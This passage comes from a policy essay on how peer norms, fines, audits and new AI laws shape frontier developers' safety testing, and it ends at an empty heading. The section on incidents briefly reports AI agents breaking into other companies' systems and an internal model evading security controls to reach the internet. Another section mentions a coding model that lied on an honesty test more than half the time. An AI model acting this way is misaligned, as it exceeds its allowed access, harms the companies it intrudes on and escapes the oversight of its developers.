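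Staff at AI companies have also publicly criticised a rival. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and pointed out that other major developers at least documented some safety testing. Their criticism was a peer sanction, and Marks appealed directly to the descriptive norm. xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch, and then published reports alongside Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November.

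The order of events is consistent with peer pressure, but xAI was under several other pressures that summer. Grok had posted antisemitic messages the day before the launch, which drew criticism from far outside the industry. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, and at the end of July it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, days before new legal duties took effect. Any of these might have led xAI to produce the report even if researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had said nothing.

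The norm that xAI had broken was also weaker than its critics implied. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. Managers at xAI could see both lapses, and in the traffic-light experiments bad examples had more influence than good ones.

### When competition shortens testing

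In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

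OpenAI's framework did not promise a particular number of weeks of testing, so the shorter tests may not count as skipping promised testing. The report also leaves open whether OpenAI knew how long its rivals tested. A company that fears losing customers can cut its testing without knowing this, so the case is better evidence of competitive pressure than of a peer norm.

In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself to "cut it a little bit short" to stay in the race. He did not accuse any company of doing so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The number of signatures is strong evidence that these employees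 feel the pressure, but it does not show how often the pressure has led a company to shorten or skip a safety test.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Homewood and colleagues found that some companies' policies, including OpenAI's, depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

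This clause is a written form of conditional compliance with a lower limit. Suppose safeguards are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. Developers A and B have the clause and both score 8. Developer C, which doesn't have it, releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. A and B may then each drop to 4, but neither can use the other as a reason to go lower, because each must stay above the rival it is responding to. In the five-company example, a single defection ended all compliance, whereas here the safeguards settle just above those of the most careless company. But if C drops to 1, A and B may drop to 2.

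The condition about overall risk restrains A and B less than it seems to. Once C's model is available, anyone who wants dangerous help can get it there, so A and B can each reason that a second source may add little risk. If both weakened their safeguards on this reasoning and C later repaired its own, the danger would then come from A and B.

The requirement to announce the change is more useful because outsiders would learn at once that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival, and they could dispute its reasons.

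In October 2024, Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model was close to certain dangerous capabilities, it would delay the release until it had suitable protections, Mint reported at the time. In February 2026, the company weakened its commitment to pause. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

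This condition depends on how close the rival is, regardless of how careful it is. If a competitor were one month behind, Anthropic would still be free to continue, even if that competitor ran every safety test it had promised. The condition therefore mainly protects Anthropic from competitive loss. How often it would allow a pause depends on what counts as a significant lead, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

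A company rule that refers to rivals is more direct evidence of their influence than similar decisions by two companies a few weeks apart, because the company has stated the connection. But the rule shows only what the company is prepared to do, and the company may never use it.

### Standards that slip without a rival

A company's standards can also fall with no rival involved. In what sociologists call "normalisation of deviance", an organisation departs from its own safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and the departure comes to seem normal. The idea comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch.

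Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies, too, could come to accept departures from safety practice as normal. The companies face pressure to release products and may treat earlier accident-free launches as proof of safety. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide, and outside oversight is weak. A company that shortens a test by one week and sees no harm could shorten the next by two, regardless of its rivals' schedules.

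On this account, managers sincerely believe they are being safe, so they never weigh the gain from skipping safety measures against a fine, as Becker assumed they would. Barkett and colleagues conclude that new rules and penalties are unlikely to be enough on their own. They recommend, among other things, safety teams that managers under pressure to launch cannot overrule.

Peer norms could make the problem worse. Barkett and colleagues note that common practice becomes the baseline when an industry has no established standard. If every developer shortened its testing at the same rate, none would look unusual, and each could point to the others as proof that its own tests were normal.

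The argument rests on three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The paper acknowledges that they show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. It does not compare them with organisations that started to cut corners and then recovered. Its account of AI companies relies more on published criticism and resignations than on records of particular decisions. The argument is best read as another plausible explanation for cases such as OpenAI's shorter tests.

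### Promising the same access for evaluators

The clearest case of one AI company matching another began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Altman replied that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

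There is little doubt that this promise was a response to a rival, because Altman made it the same day and referred to the same measure. What each company then did is a separate matter. The next month Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's:

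| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, as the assessment requires |
| Publication | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
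| Main restriction | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. His later essay criticized both companies more mildly on the same grounds. OpenAI copied the promise within a day, but took two months to act on it and delivered narrower access. This fits the idea that companies match each other most readily on what everyone can see.

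The government also gave OpenAI a reason to keep Altman's promise to match Anthropic. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its four assessments to the Accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention the promise. Without the Accord, OpenAI might have admitted evaluators later, on narrower terms, or not at all.

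### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model in research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

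A delay is more convincing than a promise because the company gives up progress. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring as much progress as twelve had the year before. The delay set Anthropic back less than this suggests because it continued its smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out.

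*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own statement a few hours later. The statement proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence and requiring developers to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI also said it would publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, even though competitors could learn from it. This would let rivals see how fast OpenAI's models were improving, but not how thoroughly OpenAI tested them.

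In the statement, Altman proposed no waiting period like the one from Anthropic's Amodei, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *AI巨头同日表态* (2026). OpenAI pointed instead to its own pause in September, when it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost". The two companies may have chosen the same day for unrelated reasons, since it was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

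OpenAI argued that shared standards would spare more careful companies "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. This is close to an offer of conditional compliance, in which OpenAI would accept limits if its rivals had to accept them too.

Google appears to have been speeding up. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary and so a weak source. The Financial Times reported on 29 November, according to 凤凰网, that the new head of Google DeepMind attributed the faster releases partly to progress in using AI to develop AI. The four releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they cannot be a response to it. They came after Amodei's call in September to slow down, but show no sign that Google took it up. Musk had also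 endorsed that call, but added that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Incidents, expected laws and investors

The companies might have taken many of these steps without influence from each other. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems. Both developers then had reasons to become more cautious, so their decisions would look similar even if neither had paid attention to the other.

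Incidents explain OpenAI's September pause better than rivalry does. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. But an incident cannot explain why Altman promised the same measure as Anthropic on the same day. It also does not directly explain Anthropic's delay, since Amodei denied that any incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. His denial is the only evidence on that point, although the summer's events had already helped convince him that development should slow down.

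Both companies also expected tougher rules. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four evaluators, so the announcement may have been aimed partly at the authorities. Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following the rules he wanted Congress to adopt.

A company can gain from a law whose requirements it already meets, because its rivals have to pay to catch up. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford would let the leading developers shut others out. A company might support such a law for this advantage, out of sincere concern about safety, or for both reasons, and outsiders could not tell which.

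Investors also gave the companies reasons to act, though it is less clear whether those reasons favored speed or caution. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock-market listings in September, and new capabilities help to justify a high share price. But a company about to sell shares also has a lot to lose from an accident or a lawsuit. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, especially as Anthropic had other news that day, including a finding in cryptography, but it does at least count against the assumption that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

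OpenAI clearly followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators, but it is much less clear that either company followed the other in slowing down. The delays went beyond what any existing policy is known to have required, so they are evidence about extra caution and only indirectly about whether companies skip what their policies require.

### What competitors may agree on

If each company would slow down provided that the others did too, they could try to agree on a slower pace. In September, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where necessary. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every developer to agree.

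Competition law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agreed to hold back new models, customers would have fewer choices, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

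The law leaves companies more freedom when they act separately. Anthropic may delay its own model and announce the delay, and a rival that reads the announcement may decide on its own to do the same. Companies can usually also share testing methods and develop technical standards, provided that these do not conceal a deal on prices or release dates. The greatest legal risk comes from companies exchanging promises to slow down, although this is the kind of promise that worked in Han and colleagues' race model.

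White House support does not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval did not entitle oil companies to fix prices.

These limits can also protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that negotiated a common testing period could likewise agree on a short one. If a law required every developer to wait, the companies would not need an agreement and would have less control over the length of the wait.

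## How AI companies respond to fines and audits

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most capable AI models, and none sets a minimum testing period. These laws require a developer to write its own safety framework, follow it and report honestly on what it did. The European Union goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and it can impose much larger fines. Skipping a safety step can now break the law in several places, but how much the penalties deter a very large company depends on what it gains by releasing early.

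### Duties and penalties

California's SB-53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it guards its model weights. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. It must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not make false statements about its safety work.

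New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the time for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

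The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide by Kodama and Chen (2026), the Act's safety requirements apply to companies that deploy in the EU a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, unless they get a waiver. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice. The code asks them to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless the models are about as safe as earlier ones, or safer. It also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release, which is the closest any of these rules come to a minimum testing period. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's safety requirements since August 2026.

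| Law | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Does it punish an unsafe release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the company failed to assess or reduce the risk as the Act requires |
| California, SB-53 | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | Only if the release breaks the company's own framework |
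| New York, RAISE Act | A new state office receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires each year; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |

### Unsafe releases and broken promises

Suppose a company finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and releases it without extra protection. If the company's framework promised to hold back such a model, the company has broken SB-53. If the framework said only that managers would consider the result before deciding, and they did, the company has followed its framework. The state then can't punish it under SB-53 as long as it publishes an honest summary, although other laws, such as those on negligence, still apply.

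The state laws also let companies change their promises. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. SB-53 does not require it to publish the change before releasing a model that relies on it, so a company could apparently relax a rule, release a model and justify the change a few weeks later. This would still improve on the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found, because the company would have to give a reason.

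SB-53 excuses a false statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow the company's framework. A company that sincerely misread its own policy could therefore still owe a penalty for violating it, even if the law excused its false statements.

European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines when a company intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act's rules, withholds or distorts information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested, such as restricting or withdrawing a model. For a company that earns most of its money from its latest model, losing the European market for several months might be worse than the fine.

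### What a fine costs in revenue

Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay from the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies. That is about $55 million a day. The company has grown since, so the fixed penalties below are now an even smaller share of its revenue.

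| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB-53, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| New York's earlier version, repeat violation | $30 million | 13 hours |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days |

New York originally set its penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which would not have changed the comparison much. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature cut them to $1 million and $3 million, bringing them close to California's.

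The EU's 3% maximum fine is based on a company's turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum equals about 11 days' revenue if sales are steady, but less than four days of current revenue if sales have since tripled. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover.

Comparing a fine with total revenue exaggerates what a company gains by skipping an audit, since customers keep paying for older models while they wait for the new one. If a developer takes in $20 billion a year and 10% of its sales depend on having the new model, a two-week delay costs it about $77 million. This estimate overstates the cost by counting all lost revenue as lost profit, but understates it by assuming that no customer leaves for good.

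For SB-53's penalties to outweigh that gain, the Attorney General would have to prove 77 separate violations and win the maximum for each. SB-53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a single release might well produce several, but finding 77 in one shortened test would be hard. A single $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would equal 1.3% of the gain in this example. In the traffic-light task, the weak penalty equaled about 18% of what a participant gained by jumping and made no visible difference.

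A 3% fine could outweigh the gain. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to do so, depending on how much the company's sales rely on the new model and how fast it has grown.

| Share of sales that depends on the new model | Cost of a two-week delay | Chance of a fine needed, steady revenue | Chance needed if revenue has tripled since last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $38 million | 6% | 19% |
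| 10% | $77 million | 13% | 38% |
| 25% | $192 million | 32% | 96% |
| 50% | $384 million | 64% | Even certainty is not enough |

The required chances would be half as large if only half of the lost revenue would have been profit, and five times as large if the Commission typically imposed a fifth of the maximum fine. A company would be sensible to expect a fine of less than 3%, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them, though it can also increase them.

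The EU calculates its maximum fine from a developer's revenue in the previous year. A developer whose revenue has tripled since then has the most to gain from an early release, but its maximum fine is based on the much smaller figure. Using current revenue instead would remove this weakness.

### Where a small fine could work

A penalty of $1 million may still deter a company from skipping a safety step if the breach is easy to see and avoiding it costs little. The best example is a late safety report, such as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can easily detect such a delay, and SB-53 now makes it a violation for any new model above the law's computing threshold.

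If a company has finished its tests, publishing a summary on time may cost it only some overtime, which a near-certain penalty of up to $1 million could easily exceed. If the tests are unfinished, publishing a proper report means postponing the launch, and the $77 million calculation applies again. The company could instead publish a summary of the little testing it has done. SB-53 may therefore lead companies to publish reports on time but not to test for longer.

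SB-53 also weakens OpenAI's excuse that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was not a frontier model. Whether a model counts as frontier now depends on the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, rather than on what the company calls it. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power a company used. Companies also have some discretion over updated models, because each company's framework sets out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

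### The chance of being caught

SB-53 doesn't provide for inspectors to visit developers, so the state has to rely on published reports and people inside the company. The law protects staff who manage serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation. Large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and show those reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Kodama and Chen add that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB-53, whatever their job.

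These protections matter most when a company shortens its tests, which leaves hardly any public trace. An employee who knows that the company cut testing from four weeks to one can now tell the Attorney General with less fear of losing their job. They may still worry about their career in an industry with few employers, and the law does not pay them for coming forward.

Competitors can't sue a developer for these penalties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that compared the three state laws, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General. A developer that suspects a rival of cheating can report it to the authorities or criticise it publicly, so it still relies mainly on peer sanctions.

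The Commission has stronger powers because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* adds that a panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office when it suspects a model poses a systemic risk. Together, these could make detection much more likely than in California, but how much more depends on how many models the Commission has the staff to examine.

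### What the Illinois audits will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses the detection problem by requiring a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They can see unredacted documents, although the developer may limit their notes and make them work on its premises. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material departures from the requirements.

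The Illinois Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and developers may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But a developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the following year. Bova expected this weakness when companies pay their own auditors. The Act also has no rule for taking money back from auditors who miss a breach.

Auditors will assess whether a company followed the rules and whether its internal controls work, but the Act sets no standard for how much testing is enough, so a weak framework could pass. Gallagher proposes borrowing from financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, a policy analyst, who has argued that a law like SB-53 may be better without detailed standards because the technology changes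 too quickly. An expert board could revise standards faster than a legislature, which partly answers this objection, but the board would still have to agree on which tests work.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so the findings will reach competitors as well as regulators. Each company will then have better evidence than rumour about whether its rivals follow their frameworks. As in the traffic-light experiments, one company breaking its framework might influence the others more than several companies following theirs.

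California's approach to publicity could work less well. From January 2027, its Attorney General must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about whistleblower complaints. If a report mentioned a dozen credible complaints, every developer would learn that some rivals were cutting corners, but not which ones. Companies that comply only when others do might then do less, while the reputations of the companies responsible would not suffer.

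### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

By December 2026, regulators had had little or no chance to impose penalties under most of these laws. New York's law was not yet in effect, and developers in Illinois had no framework they could violate. The Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, and before deciding it must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. California had had the most time to act, and the clearest test of its law involved OpenAI.

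OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Gallagher argues that these should have included safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI mentioned activating the associated safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

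OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability could also act on its own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure this ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation makes the safeguard depend on something the company cannot measure well. Even if the drafters intended this, the lack of a robust test does not show that the model lacked the ability. A cautious company would have applied the safeguards until it could rule the ability out. However, Gallagher's own organisation made the accusation, and Gallagher reports no court or regulator endorsing its reading. Gallagher accuses OpenAI of breaking its framework but does not expressly claim that it broke SB-53. A legal breach would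 also depend on whether OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework to meet its duty under that law.

The case shows how vague drafting can keep the expected penalty low even when a breach is public. Becker's p includes the chance of proving a breach as well as the chance of noticing it. If everyone notices a suspicious release but the state has only a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the expected penalty under SB-53 is at most $200,000.

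Google had a similar dispute that month over an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had done further safety checks. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, so Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that users had the new model for a week while Google cited tests of an older one.

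xAI's case is simpler but came before SB-53 took effect. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Under SB-53, the Attorney General could take such an exception to court, because a large developer now has a legal duty to follow its framework.

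### Promising less

A company can avoid a fine for breaking a promise either by keeping the promise or by promising less. Anthropic's response to SB-53 suggests that promising less is a real risk. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. According to Gallagher, this document sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

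Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. A more favourable interpretation is that a company may be willing to set itself ambitious goals only if missing one does not lead to a lawsuit, and keeping the documents separate lets it keep publishing those goals. Either way, breaking the voluntary policy would not by itself break the law, so an Illinois auditor could approve Anthropic's conduct under the legal framework even if the company had departed from the stricter policy.

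Attaching large consequences to a test can also distort its results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could force a slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but a heavier fine for releasing a model above a danger threshold would add to it unless someone other than the developer checked the test results.

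The expected penalty also depends on whether the law survives. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks. SB-53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company deciding whether to commit to years of compliance work may give the penalties less weight if it thinks they will disappear.

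### Changes before any fine

Companies sometimes change their behaviour when a law is coming, well before anyone has paid a penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, but Meta refused. Signatories were expected to follow the chapter from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it.

Signing the code has practical advantages that give managers good reasons to sign even if they don't care what their rivals think. A company that does not sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the code into account.

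Companies may also have signed because of a peer norm, since refusing would have set them apart from most of their main competitors. Meta refused anyway, so neither consideration was enough to persuade every company, but its refusal leaves open which one persuaded the others. Dated records of internal discussions might answer that, if they showed whether managers were talking about information requests or other developers' decisions.

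Legal pressure is even less likely to explain why companies adopted safety frameworks. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025, mostly before any American law required it. In SB-53, California's legislators described frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but complained that some companies reported too little. New York's legislators made nearly the same finding.

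California's SB-53 grew out of a practice among companies and still depends on it. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the law encourages disclosures that at least match those practices. The consensus that others must refer to should improve if leading companies improve their testing, but it may weaken if they all shorten their tests, without any company breaking the law.

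### A survey of managers

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* describes a randomised online experiment, first published in 2022, in which Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb asked managers how they would respond to AI regulation. The researchers gave randomly chosen managers information about one of four topics: a proposed general law on algorithms, the agency that regulated their industry, existing laws such as those on negligence and employment, or data privacy rules. A control group received none of this information.

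All four kinds of information made managers rate safety as more important when adopting AI and plan to use AI in fewer business processes the following year. The average was about 3.4 processes. The trade-off between concern and adoption was stronger in smaller firms. Managers who read about general, agency or existing law also planned to put two or three percentage points more of their AI budget into strategy, and tended to take the money from staff training and buying AI products. None of the information made managers more concerned about job losses, and some of the effects on the other ethical issues were not statistically significant.

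The result for existing law suggests that attention to the law can matter even when the penalty stays the same, because those managers were only reminded of a legal position that had not changed. The effect may therefore be smaller at a frontier developer, whose lawyers follow AI legislation closely. Reading about regulation may also have led managers to give answers that seemed responsible.

The survey measured intentions at firms that use AI, not the conduct of companies that develop it. A retailer that becomes more worried about safety can buy less AI, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would have to slow down its main business. The experiment also did not vary the size of a fine or the chance of being caught, and it gave no group information about competitors. It therefore gives some support to the idea that regulation makes managers more concerned about safety, but it does not show whether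 news about rivals would have had a stronger effect.

The researchers suggest that managers reacted most consistently to safety because it is more concrete and measurable than issues such as bias. If so, a rule that requires 20 business days of testing should affect developers more than one that requires adequate testing, even with identical fines.

### Comparisons that the starting dates allow

The laws take effect at different times, so researchers have a chance to see what each one changes. The simplest test would compare the gap between a model's release and its safety report before and after January 2026, when SB-53 set a deadline. If reports became punctual but the testing time companies disclosed stayed the same, that would support the idea that a small fine only gets companies to take cheap and visible steps.

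Researchers could test the effect of a much larger penalty by checking whether developers gave outside evaluators more time after August 2026, when the Commission became able to impose fines of up to 3%. They could also compare models released in Europe and the United States on different dates, since a company might launch in America first while it finished its European paperwork. However, the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer happened just before the change and could also explain any increase in that time.

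The start of Illinois's audits in January 2028 should be more useful for separating the effect of detection from that of punishment. Illinois adds at most $3 million to the penalty for a given violation, which is trivial for these companies, but an auditor will examine each of them every year. A clear improvement in compliance would therefore be hard to attribute to the extra fine, but it could come from either the risk of exposure or better information about rivals. The timing would help to distinguish these two, because companies that improve before anyone has published an audit cannot be reacting to what the audits revealed about their competitors.

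Developers that first pass $500 million in revenue after 2028 would provide another comparison, because their audits start 90 days later. Researchers could track each company before and after it qualifies and compare it with others that had already been through several audits. With perhaps a dozen relevant companies, one unusual case could change the result. All of them also sell across state lines, so researchers would have no group of similar developers unaffected by the state laws.

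## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Regulators have inspected and fined factories for decades, so researchers have been able to study how companies behaved afterwards. Some officials chose at random which companies to inspect or audit, and the companies they didn't choose show how the others would probably have behaved without an inspection or audit. These studies mostly record what companies did, not what managers believed about their competitors, so they are better evidence on sanctions than on peer norms. The closest test of norms comes from industry codes under which companies promised to behave better but nobody could fine them for failing.

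### Random safety inspections

California's workplace-safety inspectors pick some of the companies they visit at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that had a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but had none. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or wages, or drove companies out of business.

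Inspectors can improve safety by imposing a fine, making a future fine seem more likely, or pointing out a dangerous machine that nobody had noticed. The comparison measures the combined effect of these.

The lower compensation costs also let employers recover some of what they spent on safety. AI developers save little in this way from tests that mainly protect the public, so inspections might need to carry a stronger threat of punishment to have the same effect.

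### How one mill's fine affected the others

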